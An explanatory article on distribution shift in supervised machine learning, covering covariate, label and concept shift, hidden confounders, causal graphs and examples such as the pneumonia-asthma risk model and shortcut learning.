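# Why machine-learning models trained on correctly labelled data can still generalise poorly: hidden causes and distribution shift

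## What does a correctly labelled training set guarantee, and what does it leave out?

Supervised learning builds predictors from examples with recorded outcomes. Each example pairs an input X, such as a photograph or a set of medical measurements, with an outcome Y, such as whether the photograph shows a dog or whether the patient later developed heart failure. The recorded outcome is the example's label. A training algorithm takes many of these pairs and returns a function f that predicts the outcome for a new input. Spam filters, credit scores and many diagnostic tools work this way.

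Accurate labels are necessary for a predictor to work well, but they are not enough. A predictor trained on them can pass every standard test and still fail in use, because the cases it meets there have a different probability distribution from the training data. This difference is called distribution shift. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009) observe in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* that textbook methods assume identical training and test distributions, while the conditions in which a system is used almost always differ from those in which it was developed.

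### What training and testing promise

Standard training looks for the function with the smallest average error on the training examples:

minimise over f: (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, and the loss measures how bad the prediction f(xᵢ) is when the right answer is yᵢ. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, and minimising it empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Users care about the risk, which is the expected loss over all the cases that the joint distribution P(X,Y) can produce, where P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination of input and outcome. Nobody can collect the whole population, so the average over the training set has to serve as an estimate of the risk.

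Training error can be a poor stand-in for error on new data. *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme case of a program that memorises the training set and looks up the label of any input in that set. Its training error is zero, but it can only guess on new inputs. Flexible models often have a milder form of this problem, called overfitting, in which they fit chance patterns in one sample that do not recur in the next.

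Developers can detect this with a held-out test set. They set some examples aside at random, train on the rest, and count the mistakes on the examples set aside. Because f was chosen without using these examples, its error rate on them is an unbiased estimate of its error rate in the population. With n test cases, the standard deviation of that estimate is at most √(0.25/n). Zhang and colleagues use this to calculate that about 10,000 cases are needed to estimate the true error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. A more cautious bound, valid for any finite sample, raises the figure to about 15,000. Where data are scarce, developers use cross-validation. They split the data at random into, say, ten parts, train ten times with a different part left out each time, and average the ten test results.

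Test sets also become less reliable with reuse. If a team tries twenty models on the same test set, one may score well by luck. If the team looks at each score before designing the next model, information from the test set leaks into the design. The remedy is to switch to a fresh test set and use it rarely.

In learning theory, *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) cites results showing that the error of some algorithms, including nearest-neighbour classifiers and neural networks, converges to the lowest achievable error given enough independent cases from one fixed distribution. That error may still be high. If the recorded measurements carry little information about heart failure, for example, no algorithm will predict it well from them. The need for enough data and informative inputs also qualifies the statement in *An introduction to domain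 adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) that a classifier trained on an unbiased sample will predict new samples accurately. For deep neural networks, the guarantees that theory can give in advance are of little practical help. According to Zhang and colleagues, they would require perhaps trillions of examples, where thousands often suffice. Practitioners therefore rely mostly on the held-out test.

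All of this assumes that the training, test and future cases are drawn independently from the same distribution, P(X,Y). Schölkopf and colleagues point out that benchmark builders can ensure this by splitting one collection into training and test sets. A hospital or bank that installs a predictor has no such control over which patients or customers it will see. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, writes that the standard guarantees break down once a model operates under a different distribution.

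### Why a random split cannot reveal the problem

Overfitting shows up as a gap between the error on training examples and the error on held-out ones. Wrong labels are errors in the records, such as a file that lists pneumonia for a patient who never had it. A model trained on such files learns the wrong relation even for the hospital that supplied them. A held-out test may miss these errors because its labels contain the same mistakes, but a doctor can find them by rechecking a sample of the files. Neither comparing the two error rates nor rechecking the labels reveals distribution shift, since both rates can be equally low and every label correct.

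Zhang and colleagues describe a company, which some of them had worked with, that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of mainly older men. The company could easily get samples from patients but not from healthy older men, so it collected blood from university students instead. The labels were correct, since the patients were ill and the students were well. But a classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet, alcohol consumption and much else unrelated to the disease. If the company had held out a random tenth of its samples for testing, the classifier would still have done well, because that tenth would have contained the same kinds of patients and students.

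With any random split, held-out error estimates the average loss under the training distribution, but users experience the average loss under the deployment distribution. A larger test set reduces the uncertainty about the first average but not about the second. Cross-validation has the same limit because every fold is a random part of the same data. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a classifier for cats and dogs. If the pictures stay the same in deployment but all the labels swap, so that P(Y|X) becomes 1 − P(Y|X), nothing computed from the training data or from new unlabelled pictures could reveal the swap. They conclude that learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the two distributions relate.

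A developer can do better by holding out a whole domain, meaning a place, period or institution whose data follow one distribution. For example, the developer can train on four hospitals and test on a fifth, or train on earlier years and test on the latest. The test then includes a difference between distributions, but it covers only differences among the domains already collected, and deployment may bring others.

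### Three kinds of shift

Which assumption is reasonable depends on which part of the joint distribution changes. Probability theory allows two ways of taking it apart:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

In the left-hand version, one draws an input and then an outcome from the probabilities for that input. In the right-hand version, one draws the outcome first and then an input from the probabilities for that outcome. Every joint distribution can be written both ways. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) notes that the left-hand version is convenient for causal prediction, where the inputs cause the outcome. The right-hand version is convenient for anticausal prediction, where the outcome causes the inputs, as when predicting a disease from its symptoms.

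Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). For example, users might send cartoons to a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs. The pictures look different from the training data, but the correct label for any given picture hasn't changed.

Label shift refers to a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same, not to mistaken labels. For example, influenza is more common in January than in July, but people who have it are equally likely to have a fever in either month.

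Concept shift is any change in P(Y|X), whatever its cause. Zhang and colleagues give the example of soft drinks, whose name varies by region in the United States. A program that predicts which word a customer will use for the same drink therefore has to make different predictions in different regions.

These definitions overlap, as the influenza example shows. Suppose that 80% of people with influenza and 10% of people without it have a fever. If 5% of the population is infected, then among 1,000 people 40 have influenza with a fever and 95 have a fever without influenza, so the probability that a person with a fever has influenza is about 30%. If 30% of the population is infected, the counts become 240 and 70, and the probability rises to about 77%. P(Y|X) has more than doubled, although P(X|Y) is unchanged. A label shift therefore normally causes a concept shift too. The exception is when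 the input fully determines the outcome, because P(Y|X) is then always 0 or 1 and a change in how common each outcome is cannot alter it.

| | Inputs: P(X) | Outcome given inputs | Outcome: P(Y) | Inputs given outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | changes | same | usually changes | usually changes |
| Label shift | usually changes | usually changes | changes | same |
| Concept shift | may change | changes | may change | may change |

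Published definitions often leave the less certain cells of such a table blank, as González and colleagues found, which causes some of the confusion in the field. Researchers also disagree about terms. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) collects definitions of covariate shift. Some require P(Y|X) to stay fixed, but one, from a paper by Cieslak and Chawla, requires it to change. Label shift also goes by "prior probability shift", "target shift", "class-prior change" and several other names.

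The definition of concept shift varies most. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same or, where the outcome causes the inputs, P(X|Y) changes while P(Y) stays the same. They do not name the cases in which both parts change, which they judged to be rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. Zhang and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a change in what the labels mean. *GeSS* (2023), a benchmark for models of scientific data, defines concept shift as a change in the probability of the outcome given the causal part of the input, so a change involving only the rest of the input does not count. It defines covariate shift as a change in P(X), the distribution of the whole input, that leaves that conditional probability unchanged.

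The choice of definition can change how a shift is classified. Zhang and colleagues call the blood-test case an extreme covariate shift. But in the company's data, nearly every sample with the hormone profile of an older man came from a sick man, while in a clinic many such samples would come from healthy men. P(Y|X) therefore differs between the two, which makes this a concept shift under the broad definition. The broad definition is practical because anyone with labelled data from both domains can check whether it applies, without first working out what causes what.

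### Causal graphs and mechanisms

Explaining why P(Y|X) changed does require knowledge of causes. The usual tool is a causal graph, a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Schölkopf and colleagues introduce it with the example of storks, whose frequency across Europe predicts the human birth rate reasonably well. Three graphs could account for this: storks → births, births → storks, or storks ← economic development → births. In the last graph, economic development is a confounder, a variable that affects both the input and the outcome. Records of storks and births alone cannot distinguish the three graphs, because each can generate the same joint distribution. But only the first implies that bringing more storks into a country would lead to more births.

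A graph with four variables is enough for the remaining terms. Take a deliberately simple picture of heart failure:

- exercise → blood pressure
- exercise → heart failure
- blood pressure → heart failure
- inherited condition → heart failure

Exercise is a confounder of blood pressure and heart failure. If the hospital does not record the inherited condition, that condition is a hidden cause, because it affects the outcome but is missing from the data. It is not a confounder here, because no arrow runs from it to blood pressure or exercise. In the stork example, economic development is a confounder, and it is also a hidden cause if it is unrecorded.

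Following the arrows gives a third way to take a joint distribution apart, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes. Write E for exercise, B for blood pressure, G for the inherited condition and F for heart failure:

P(E, G, B, F) = P(E) · P(G) · P(B|E) · P(F|B, E, G)

The last two factors describe mechanisms. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) describes a mechanism as the process by which a variable depends on its direct causes. P(E) and P(G) are only frequencies, since nothing in the graph causes exercise or the inherited condition. Schölkopf and colleagues count such frequencies as mechanisms too, which lets them write that every change in a distribution comes from a change in some mechanism. The narrower usage distinguishes a rise in the frequency of inherited heart disease from a change in the body's response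 to high blood pressure, which needs a different explanation.

Causal accounts of distribution shift assume that one mechanism can change while the others stay fixed. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with weather stations. Altitude affects temperature, and Austrian and Swiss stations will differ in how many sit at each altitude. The distribution of temperature at a given altitude, P(temperature|altitude), should be nearly the same in both countries, because the same physics produces it. If the joint distribution were instead split into P(temperature) and P(altitude|temperature), both factors would differ between the countries, and this would hide the relationship they share.

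*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) supports the assumption with an argument from coincidence. A child chooses where to release a ball, and a light barrier measures the ball's speed. Replacing the child changes the distribution of starting positions, and moving the light barrier changes how measured speed depends on starting position. Either change can happen alone. Changing the distribution of speeds without changing the distribution of starting positions for each speed would require altering both the child's behaviour and the apparatus by matching amounts. This is possible, but unlikely to happen by accident.

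The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is a stronger claim that often accompanies this one. It holds that small changes in a distribution usually involve only a few of the factors. This is a working assumption about how the world tends to behave, and no theorem supports it. Researchers still build it into their methods. For example, *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) gives each factor a low prior probability of changing in any new domain. The assumption would poorly fit a hospital that replaces its scanners, referral rules and record system in the same year.

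### Concept shift and mechanism change

A change in P(Y|X) sometimes, but not always, means that the process behind the outcome has changed. For example, the process changes when psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis, so that the same symptoms lead to a different label.

In other cases a different mechanism has changed. Zhang and colleagues imagine a lender who notices that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than applicants in trainers, and starts to lend on that basis. Applicants catch on, and soon they all wear Oxfords. The probability of repayment given Oxfords falls because people now choose their shoes differently, even though what makes a person able to repay a loan has not changed.

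And P(Y|X) can change with every mechanism intact. The influenza example was one such case, since only the frequency of the disease moved. Hidden causes supply another. If the hospital records exercise and blood pressure but not the inherited condition, the relation available for learning is an average over the people who have the condition and the people who do not:

P(F|B, E) = Σ P(F|B, E, g) · P(g), summed over the values g of the inherited condition

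In a region where the condition is more common, the left-hand side is higher, but P(F|B, E, G) is unchanged. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) uses the terms "cause variability" and "mechanism variability" for this contrast. In Michel's example from language, the toxicity of a reclaimed slur depends on the speaker, whom the dataset does not record.

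A concept shift is a change in the statistical relationship between the recorded inputs and the label, and a change in mechanism is one possible cause. It may not be possible to identify the cause from the records alone. If an unrecorded condition becomes more common, the resulting table of exercise, blood pressure and heart failure can be exactly the same as if the heart's response to blood pressure had changed.

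## How can an unrecorded cause make a good predictor fail?

In the mid-1990s a project involving several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of these models consisted of readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

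The labels were correct, and the pattern was in the data. Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. Without that treatment, asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent home patients who needed hospital care.

### Asthma and intensive care

Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose that without intensive care, pneumonia kills 20% of patients with asthma and 10% of other patients. With intensive care it kills 5% and 2.5%. Asthma doubles the risk in both cases. At the training hospital, 90% of asthmatics and 10% of other patients receive intensive care, but the data do not record who received it. The death rates in the data are then:

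asthma: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

no asthma: 0.1 × 2.5% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.25%

A model trained on these records will predict a lower risk for asthmatics. A held-out test will confirm the prediction, because the test patients received the same care as the training patients. Now suppose that another hospital installs the model, and that only 10% of its patients, with or without asthma, receive intensive care:

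asthma: 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.5%

no asthma: 0.1 × 2.5% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.25%

Asthmatics now die at twice the rate of other patients and at almost three times the rate that the model predicts. The change need not show up in the inputs, because asthma can be equally common at both hospitals, which leaves P(X) unchanged. Every label is still correct. If one patient in ten has asthma, the overall death rate rises only from 9.0% to 10.2%.

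This is a concept shift, because P(Y|X) has changed. The two hospitals differ in how they decide who receives intensive care, but asthma and intensive care affect the risk of death in the same way at both. In a causal graph, asthma affects death both directly and through intensive care. Intensive care is a hidden cause of death but not a confounder, because it does not affect whether a patient has asthma. The statistical relation between asthma and death reverses between the hospitals, even though asthma is a true cause of death in this example.

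The real effect was smaller than the invented one, but it has turned up repeatedly. Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. They trained a model that adds up a separate risk score for each feature and for some pairs of features, so that doctors can inspect every score. On 4,352 held-out patients its AUROC was 0.857, better than the four other methods in the comparison. (AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; 0.5 is chance.) Like its predecessor, the model still learned that asthma lowers the risk. It also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk, two patterns the 1990s team had not noticed.

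*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) estimated the size of these effects in pneumonia records from 1989. After adjustment for the other recorded risk factors, the odds of death were 20% lower for patients with a history of asthma, 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower for those with a history of chest pain. Different models gave similar estimates.

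The claim that treatment explains the asthma pattern rests partly on medical judgement, because the 46 features in the pneumonia data describe the patients and not their treatment. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a 2017 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana reports that the doctors thought asthmatics probably went straight to hospital or intensive care, and probably also noticed breathing trouble earlier and sought help sooner. If both are true, the pattern has at least two hidden causes, and a change in admission policy would remove only one.

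Later data support the general explanation. Lengerich and colleagues examined about three decades of intensive-care records from one hospital system. Very high blood sodium is dangerous, yet patients with levels above 155 milliequivalents per litre had a lower risk of death than patients at 145. The newest records, which include treatments, show that doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients with very high sodium. This is still an association, but the treatment explanation predicts it.

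Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, object to the usual account of the asthma case. The researchers who published a pneumonia model in 1997 wanted to know how likely patients were to survive at home, but their data showed how likely patients were to survive with usual hospital care. They explicitly assumed that the two probabilities were similar for low-risk patients, which was false for asthmatics. According to Lasko and colleagues, the model therefore predicted survival with hospital care well, but its users needed predictions of survival at home. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) makes the related argument that the death records were accurate, but the quantity of interest was the risk of death if all patients received care of the same quality.

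This objection is compatible with explaining the failure by distribution shift. If a hospital follows the model's advice and sends "low-risk" asthmatics home, that advice makes the deployment distribution differ from the training distribution. In the invented example, 20% of asthmatics who don't get intensive care die. But the objection does affect which data to collect next, because ten more hospitals with the same admission habits would give the same misleading 6.5%. Learning the risk at home requires data on asthmatics who stayed at home, or an assumption that connects their risk to that of the patients in hospital.

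### A confounder that becomes rarer

Intensive care affected only the outcome. A hidden confounder also affects the inputs, so more of the joint distribution changes when the confounder becomes more or less common.

Let U be whether a person smokes, X whether the person carries a lighter, and Y whether the person has a persistent cough. Smoking affects both carrying a lighter and having a cough, but neither of these affects the other. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 80% of smokers carry a lighter and 90% have a cough. Among non-smokers, 20% carry a lighter and 10% have a cough. Within each group, people with lighters are no more likely to have a cough than people without them. The dataset records lighters and coughs but not smoking.

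In the training data, half the people smoke. Out of 1,000 people, 500 carry lighters, and 370 of those, or 74%, cough. These 370 are 360 smokers and 10 non-smokers. The most accurate rule is "predict Y = X", which means predicting a cough for everyone with a lighter and for nobody else.

In deployment, only 10% of people smoke. Out of 1,000 people, 260 now carry lighters, and 90 of those 260 have a cough (72 smokers and 18 non-smokers). The probability of a cough given a lighter is therefore 90/260, or about 35%.

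| | Half of people smoke | One in ten smokes |
|---|---|---|
| People who carry a lighter | 50% | 26% |
| People who cough | 50% | 18% |
| Lighter carriers among people who cough | 74% | 50% |
| People who cough among lighter carriers | 74% | 35% |
| Accuracy of "predict Y = X" | 74% | 74% |
| Accuracy of "nobody coughs" | 50% | 82% |

P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) have all changed, although smoking affects lighters and coughs as it did before. This is therefore neither a covariate shift nor a label shift, and corrections designed for either one rely on an assumption that is false here.

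Comparing accuracy in training and deployment would not reveal the problem either. The rule "predict Y = X" is right for 74% of smokers and 74% of non-smokers, so its accuracy stays at 74% however many people smoke. But in deployment 65% of the rule's positive predictions are false, up from 26% in training. The rule is also less accurate than predicting that nobody coughs, because the change in smoking, the hidden cause, made that prediction more accurate without affecting the rule's accuracy.

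### The general formula

Both examples follow from one identity. To find the probability of Y given X, one can add up the probabilities of Y occurring together with each possible value u of the hidden variable. The definition of conditional probability then splits each term in two:

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y, u|X) = Σ P(Y|X, u) · P(u|X), summed over the values u of U

The relation between inputs and outcome is thus a weighted average of the risks P(Y|X, u) within each hidden group, where the weights P(u|X) are the groups' shares among people with input X. Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* to explain why the usual assumptions of covariate shift and label shift fail when an unrecorded confounder changes.

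For asthmatics, the group risks are 5% and 20%, and their weights change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9. For people with lighters, the risk of a cough is 90% among smokers and 10% among non-smokers. Smokers make up 80% of lighter carriers in training (400 of 500) but only 31% in deployment (80 of 260). With these shares, the formula gives 74% in training and 35% in deployment, as before.

P(Y|X) can therefore change in two ways. The risks within the groups can change, as they would if a new drug made intensive care more effective. Or the weights can change while those risks stay the same. When U affects X, Bayes' rule breaks the weights down further:

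P(u|X) = P(X|u) · P(u) / P(X)

The weights can change because the hidden cause becomes more or less common, as when people stop smoking, or because the hidden cause's link to the input changes. If non-smokers started to carry lighters for candles, a lighter would be weaker evidence of a cough, even with as many smokers as before. In the asthma example, the arrow runs from X to U, so P(u|X) is itself a mechanism, the hospital's practice of assigning care.

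The formula also shows when a change in how common U is does not change P(Y|X). This happens if U makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same X, since an average of equal numbers does not depend on the weights. It also happens if X reveals U. For example, if the inputs included a blood test that identified smokers perfectly, every weight would be 0 or 1, and a fall in smoking would change only P(X). Richer inputs can bring a model closer to this second condition. Prashant and colleagues prove that, as the number of sufficiently informative features grows, each value of U comes to have at least some inputs that identify it almost with certainty, though other inputs may remain ambiguous.

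The group risks also limit how far P(Y|X) can move, because P(Y|X) is an average of them and cannot lie outside their range. With the invented numbers, the death rate of asthmatics must stay between 5% and 20%, whatever share of them receives intensive care. But calculating this range requires the risk in each hidden group, which the training data do not contain.

P(X|Y) is also a weighted average over U, so a change in the distribution of U can alter it too. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) points out that a change in a hidden variable can produce a covariate shift, a label shift, a concept shift or all three, depending on whether that variable causes X, Y or both.

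### Changes in measurement and selection

The relation between inputs and outcome can also change because of how an institution measures its cases, or which cases it records.

In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) imagine a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model works at one hospital but fails at another. The inputs are distributed differently at the two hospitals, so investigators try importance weighting, which gives more weight to training cases that resemble the new hospital's patients. This barely helps because the difference comes from the hospitals using different monitors, and the solution is to calibrate the measurements.

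Weighting fails here because the link between the hidden cause, true blood pressure, and the recorded input has changed. Suppose the new monitors show blood pressures 10 points too high. A patient whose true pressure is 90 then has a reading of 100. In the training data, patients with a reading of 100 had a true pressure of 100, and giving them more weight does not change the risk that the model associates with that reading. Subtracting 10 points from each new reading fixes the problem.

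Records often contain traces of such conventions. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. Caruana and colleagues found no recorded heart rate between 40 and 120 beats per minute. If another hospital enters a normal rate as 75, the model will receive a value unlike any in its training data. Patients with no measurement of blood urea nitrogen, an indicator of kidney function, also had a lower risk, probably because doctors did not order the test for patients who looked healthy. The missing value therefore reflected the doctor's impression of the patient, and it would lose that meaning at a hospital that tested everyone.

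Lasko and colleagues argue that this problem is pervasive in medical records, and doubt that any recorded variable could have the same distribution everywhere. The contents of a record depend on which tests a doctor orders, when and why, and on instruments, staff and financial incentives. Definitions of outcomes also change. Butler and colleagues cite the move from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria, which replaced signs of inflammation with signs of organ dysfunction and so changed which patients count as having sepsis.

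Selection can create a correlation between otherwise unrelated variables. Butler and colleagues describe a hospital where both severe asthma and heart failure lead to admission. As an illustration, suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 100 have severe asthma and 100 have heart failure, and the two conditions are independent. Then 10 people have both, 90 have only asthma and 90 have only heart failure. The hospital admits only the 190 people with at least one condition. Of its 100 patients with asthma, 10 have heart failure. All 90 patients without asthma have heart failure, because they would not otherwise have been admitted. Among the patients, asthma therefore looks strongly protective against heart failure.

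A hospital with a more inclusive policy also admits 270 of the 810 people with neither condition. Of its 360 patients without asthma, 90 (25%) have heart failure, while the rate among asthmatics is still 10%. So the relation between asthma and heart failure differs between the two hospitals even if they serve identical towns. Statisticians call admission a collider here because arrows from two causes meet at it in a causal diagram. Looking only at cases with a particular value of a collider can make its independent causes appear related.

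The effect of selection in general follows from Bayes' rule:

P(Y|X, selected) = P(Y|X) · P(selected|X, Y) / P(selected|X)

If selection depends only on X, the last two factors cancel, so P(Y|X) stays the same and this is covariate shift. If selection depends only on Y, P(X|Y) stays the same and this is label shift. If it depends on both, P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) can both change. The company that compared blood from ill older men with blood from healthy students had selected its cases by both disease and age.

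### Predicting effects and predicting causes

The shifts one should expect also depend on whether X causes Y or Y causes X. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) compares causal prediction (of effects from causes) with anticausal prediction (of causes from effects). Reading handwritten digits is anticausal, because the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image of a 7.

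The causal direction between image and label can be hard to determine. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion cannot change the result of a biopsy, so predicting the biopsy result from the photograph is anticausal. If the label is instead a dermatologist's verdict on the lesion's appearance, editing the photograph could change the label, so the task is causal. Outlining a tumour on a scan is causal for the same reason. The direction is less clear for labels taken from radiology reports, because the radiologist may have seen blood tests as well as the image.

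Schölkopf and colleagues base their argument on an assumption they call independence of mechanism and input. Under this assumption, P(effect|cause) contains no information about P(cause), and a mechanism need not change when the distribution of causes does, as in the weather-station example. In causal prediction, the input X is the cause, so covariate shift is the natural case. A model may still need adjustment, because training on limited data favours simple functions that fit well where training inputs are common but may fit badly elsewhere.

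In anticausal prediction the mechanism is P(X|Y), and the natural case is label shift. Label shift usually changes both P(Y|X), as the influenza example showed, and P(X). In that example, the share of people with a fever rose from 13.5% to 31%. So in anticausal prediction, a change in the inputs can be a sign that the right predictions have changed.

Schölkopf and colleagues also assume that there are no hidden confounders. They consider independence plausible for a natural mechanism that works in the same way whatever its inputs are. Hospital admission fits this description poorly because doctors choose a treatment by looking at the patient. The asthma example is a case of causal prediction in which P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same. The independence assumption allows mechanisms to change, so the example does not contradict it, but it does show that causal prediction offers little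 protection when human decisions form part of the path from X to Y.

The same assumption leads to a testable prediction about semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains on a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones. Unlabelled cases provide information only about P(X). In causal prediction, P(X) should contain no information about P(Y|X), so they should not help. They may help in anticausal prediction because, for example, if photographs of malignant and benign lesions form two clusters, unlabelled photographs can help locate the boundary between them.

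Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against other researchers' published results. They sorted the datasets by causal direction and put tasks with a hidden confounder in the same group as the anticausal ones.

- In eight benchmark datasets, semi-supervised learning did not significantly improve accuracy on the only causal dataset, but it helped on most of the anticausal or confounded ones.
- In 26 further classification datasets, it did not significantly reduce errors on the three causal ones, but it did on several of the anticausal or confounded ones.
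- In 31 regression datasets, where the outcome is a number, it reduced the error on all seven anticausal ones (p = 0.0156). On the nine causal ones there was usually little improvement (p = 0.6523).

The pattern fits the prediction, but the evidence for "no help" is weak. It comes from one, three and nine causal datasets, which are too few for a non-significant result to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers also call their sorting of the classification datasets subjective.

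Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, using a larger collection of published results on language tasks. Semi-supervised learning improved performance by an average of 0.04 percentage points in 55 causal cases and 1.70 points in 50 anticausal ones (p = 0.011). The causal results varied widely (standard deviation 4.23 points), so the method evidently helped in some causal cases and hurt in others.

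They also ran an experiment where they controlled the causal direction. They encrypted English sentences by replacing each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and added random noise to whichever text was to be the effect. They then trained models to translate between the two and scored the output from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the correct text. Unlabelled data raised the score by 38 points in both anticausal tasks, but only by 1.8 and 4.1 points in the causal ones. However, the anticausal models started at about 8, compared with 17 to 19 for the causal models, so they had more room to improve. The small gains in the causal tasks suggest that "should not help" is too strong. One possible reason, given by Castro and colleagues, is that unlabelled data can make an imperfect model's estimates more stable even when P(X) contains no information about P(Y|X).

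Jin and colleagues tested a second prediction that bears more directly on distribution shift. If P(Y|X) is more stable in causal tasks, adapting a model to a new domain with a small amount of labelled data should work better in those tasks. As predicted, the average gain was larger in the 22 causal cases (5.18 points) than in the 11 anticausal ones (1.26 points; p = 0.023). They warn that published results may be a biased selection and that researchers have put unequal effort into different tasks. Causal direction thus seems useful for predicting average results across tasks, but much less so for any single task.

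### One pattern, several causes

Knowing that P(Y|X) has changed is not enough to choose a remedy. Butler and colleagues address this with augmented causal graphs, which include a square node called a shift variable. This node represents the setting, such as the hospital or the period before or after COVID-19. An arrow from the shift variable to another variable means that the distribution of that variable given its direct causes may differ between settings. If there is no arrow, that distribution stays the same.

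For the asthma example, the graph would have these arrows:

- asthma → intensive care
- asthma → death
- intensive care → death
- hospital (shift variable) → intensive care

But an investigator with only the records would see that 6.5% of asthmatics died at one hospital and 18.5% at the other, while the rate for other patients was 9.25% at both. A different arrow from the shift variable can account for the same death rates.

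| The shift variable points to | What could have happened | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | The share of asthmatics who receive it is 10% instead of 90%. | Recording who receives intensive care |
| Death | As many asthmatics receive intensive care, but 18.3% of those who do die, instead of 5%. | New outcome data, since the old risks no longer apply |
| Admission | The hospital sends mild cases of asthma elsewhere. | Recording severity, or data on people whom the hospital did not admit |

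The last row starts with 1,000 asthmatics who have the original death rate, so 65 die and 935 survive. If the second hospital sends 649 of the mild cases elsewhere and all of them survive, its records will contain 65 deaths among 351 asthmatics, or 18.5%, even though no patient's risk has changed. The share of asthmatics in its records would normally fall too, which might reveal that patients were being sent elsewhere, but it need not fall if asthma is more common in the surrounding area.

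Different causes of failure need different remedies. If intensive care has become less effective, a model that combines the old death rates with new records of who received it will still be wrong. If admission has changed, Butler and colleagues suggest weighting each training case by one divided by its probability of admission. This recovers the relation in the whole population, but estimating the probability requires data on people who were not admitted. Weighting would not correct for a badly calibrated monitor.

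Another of their examples concerns a model that predicts whether a patient will develop severe dementia within two years. Its inputs are a biomarker (a biological measurement related to the disease) and whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. Brain degeneration, which the data do not record, affects the biomarker, the prescription and the outcome. One clinic prescribes the drug only when symptoms are advanced, so a prescription there means severe dementia is probably close. Another clinic prescribes it at the first signs. A model trained on data from the first clinic will therefore predict severe dementia too often at the second.

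Here the shift variable points to the prescription, and Butler and colleagues recommend leaving the prescription out and relying on the biomarker. But if performance drops only slightly at the new clinic, keeping the prescription may be better, because it carries information about the outcome. Suppose instead that the clinics prescribe in the same way but patients at one of them have more advanced degeneration. The shift variable then points to the hidden cause. Leaving out the prescription would not solve the problem, because the relation between the biomarker and the outcome would generally change too, as the relation between lighters and coughs did.

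Butler and colleagues concede that graphs of real systems are often incomplete or wrong. Drawing a useful graph requires information from outside the dataset, such as which monitors a hospital uses, which patients it admits and when its doctors prescribe a drug.

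## Why does training choose a predictor that will break?

Standard training uses no such outside information. It ranks predictors only by their average loss on the training examples, so a predictor that uses a feature reflecting a hospital's habits ranks as high as one that uses a feature reflecting the disease if their losses are equal. If those habits differ in deployment, the first feature is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in training but its link to the label does not hold in deployment. A stable feature is one whose link to the label holds in both settings.

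### When the shortcut adds information

A shortcut may contain information about the label that the stable features lack. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines this case by two conditions:

training: P(Y|stable, shortcut) ≠ P(Y|stable)

deployment: P(Y|stable, shortcut) = P(Y|stable)

Suppose photographs of cats and dogs are so blurred that the animal's shape gives the right answer only 80% of the time. A watermark gives the right answer 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the shape's. Only the watermark is right in 18% of the photographs, and only the shape in 8%, so the most accurate rule follows the watermark whenever the two disagree. If watermarks later appear at random, that rule will be right half the time, while a rule based on shape would still be right 80% of the time.

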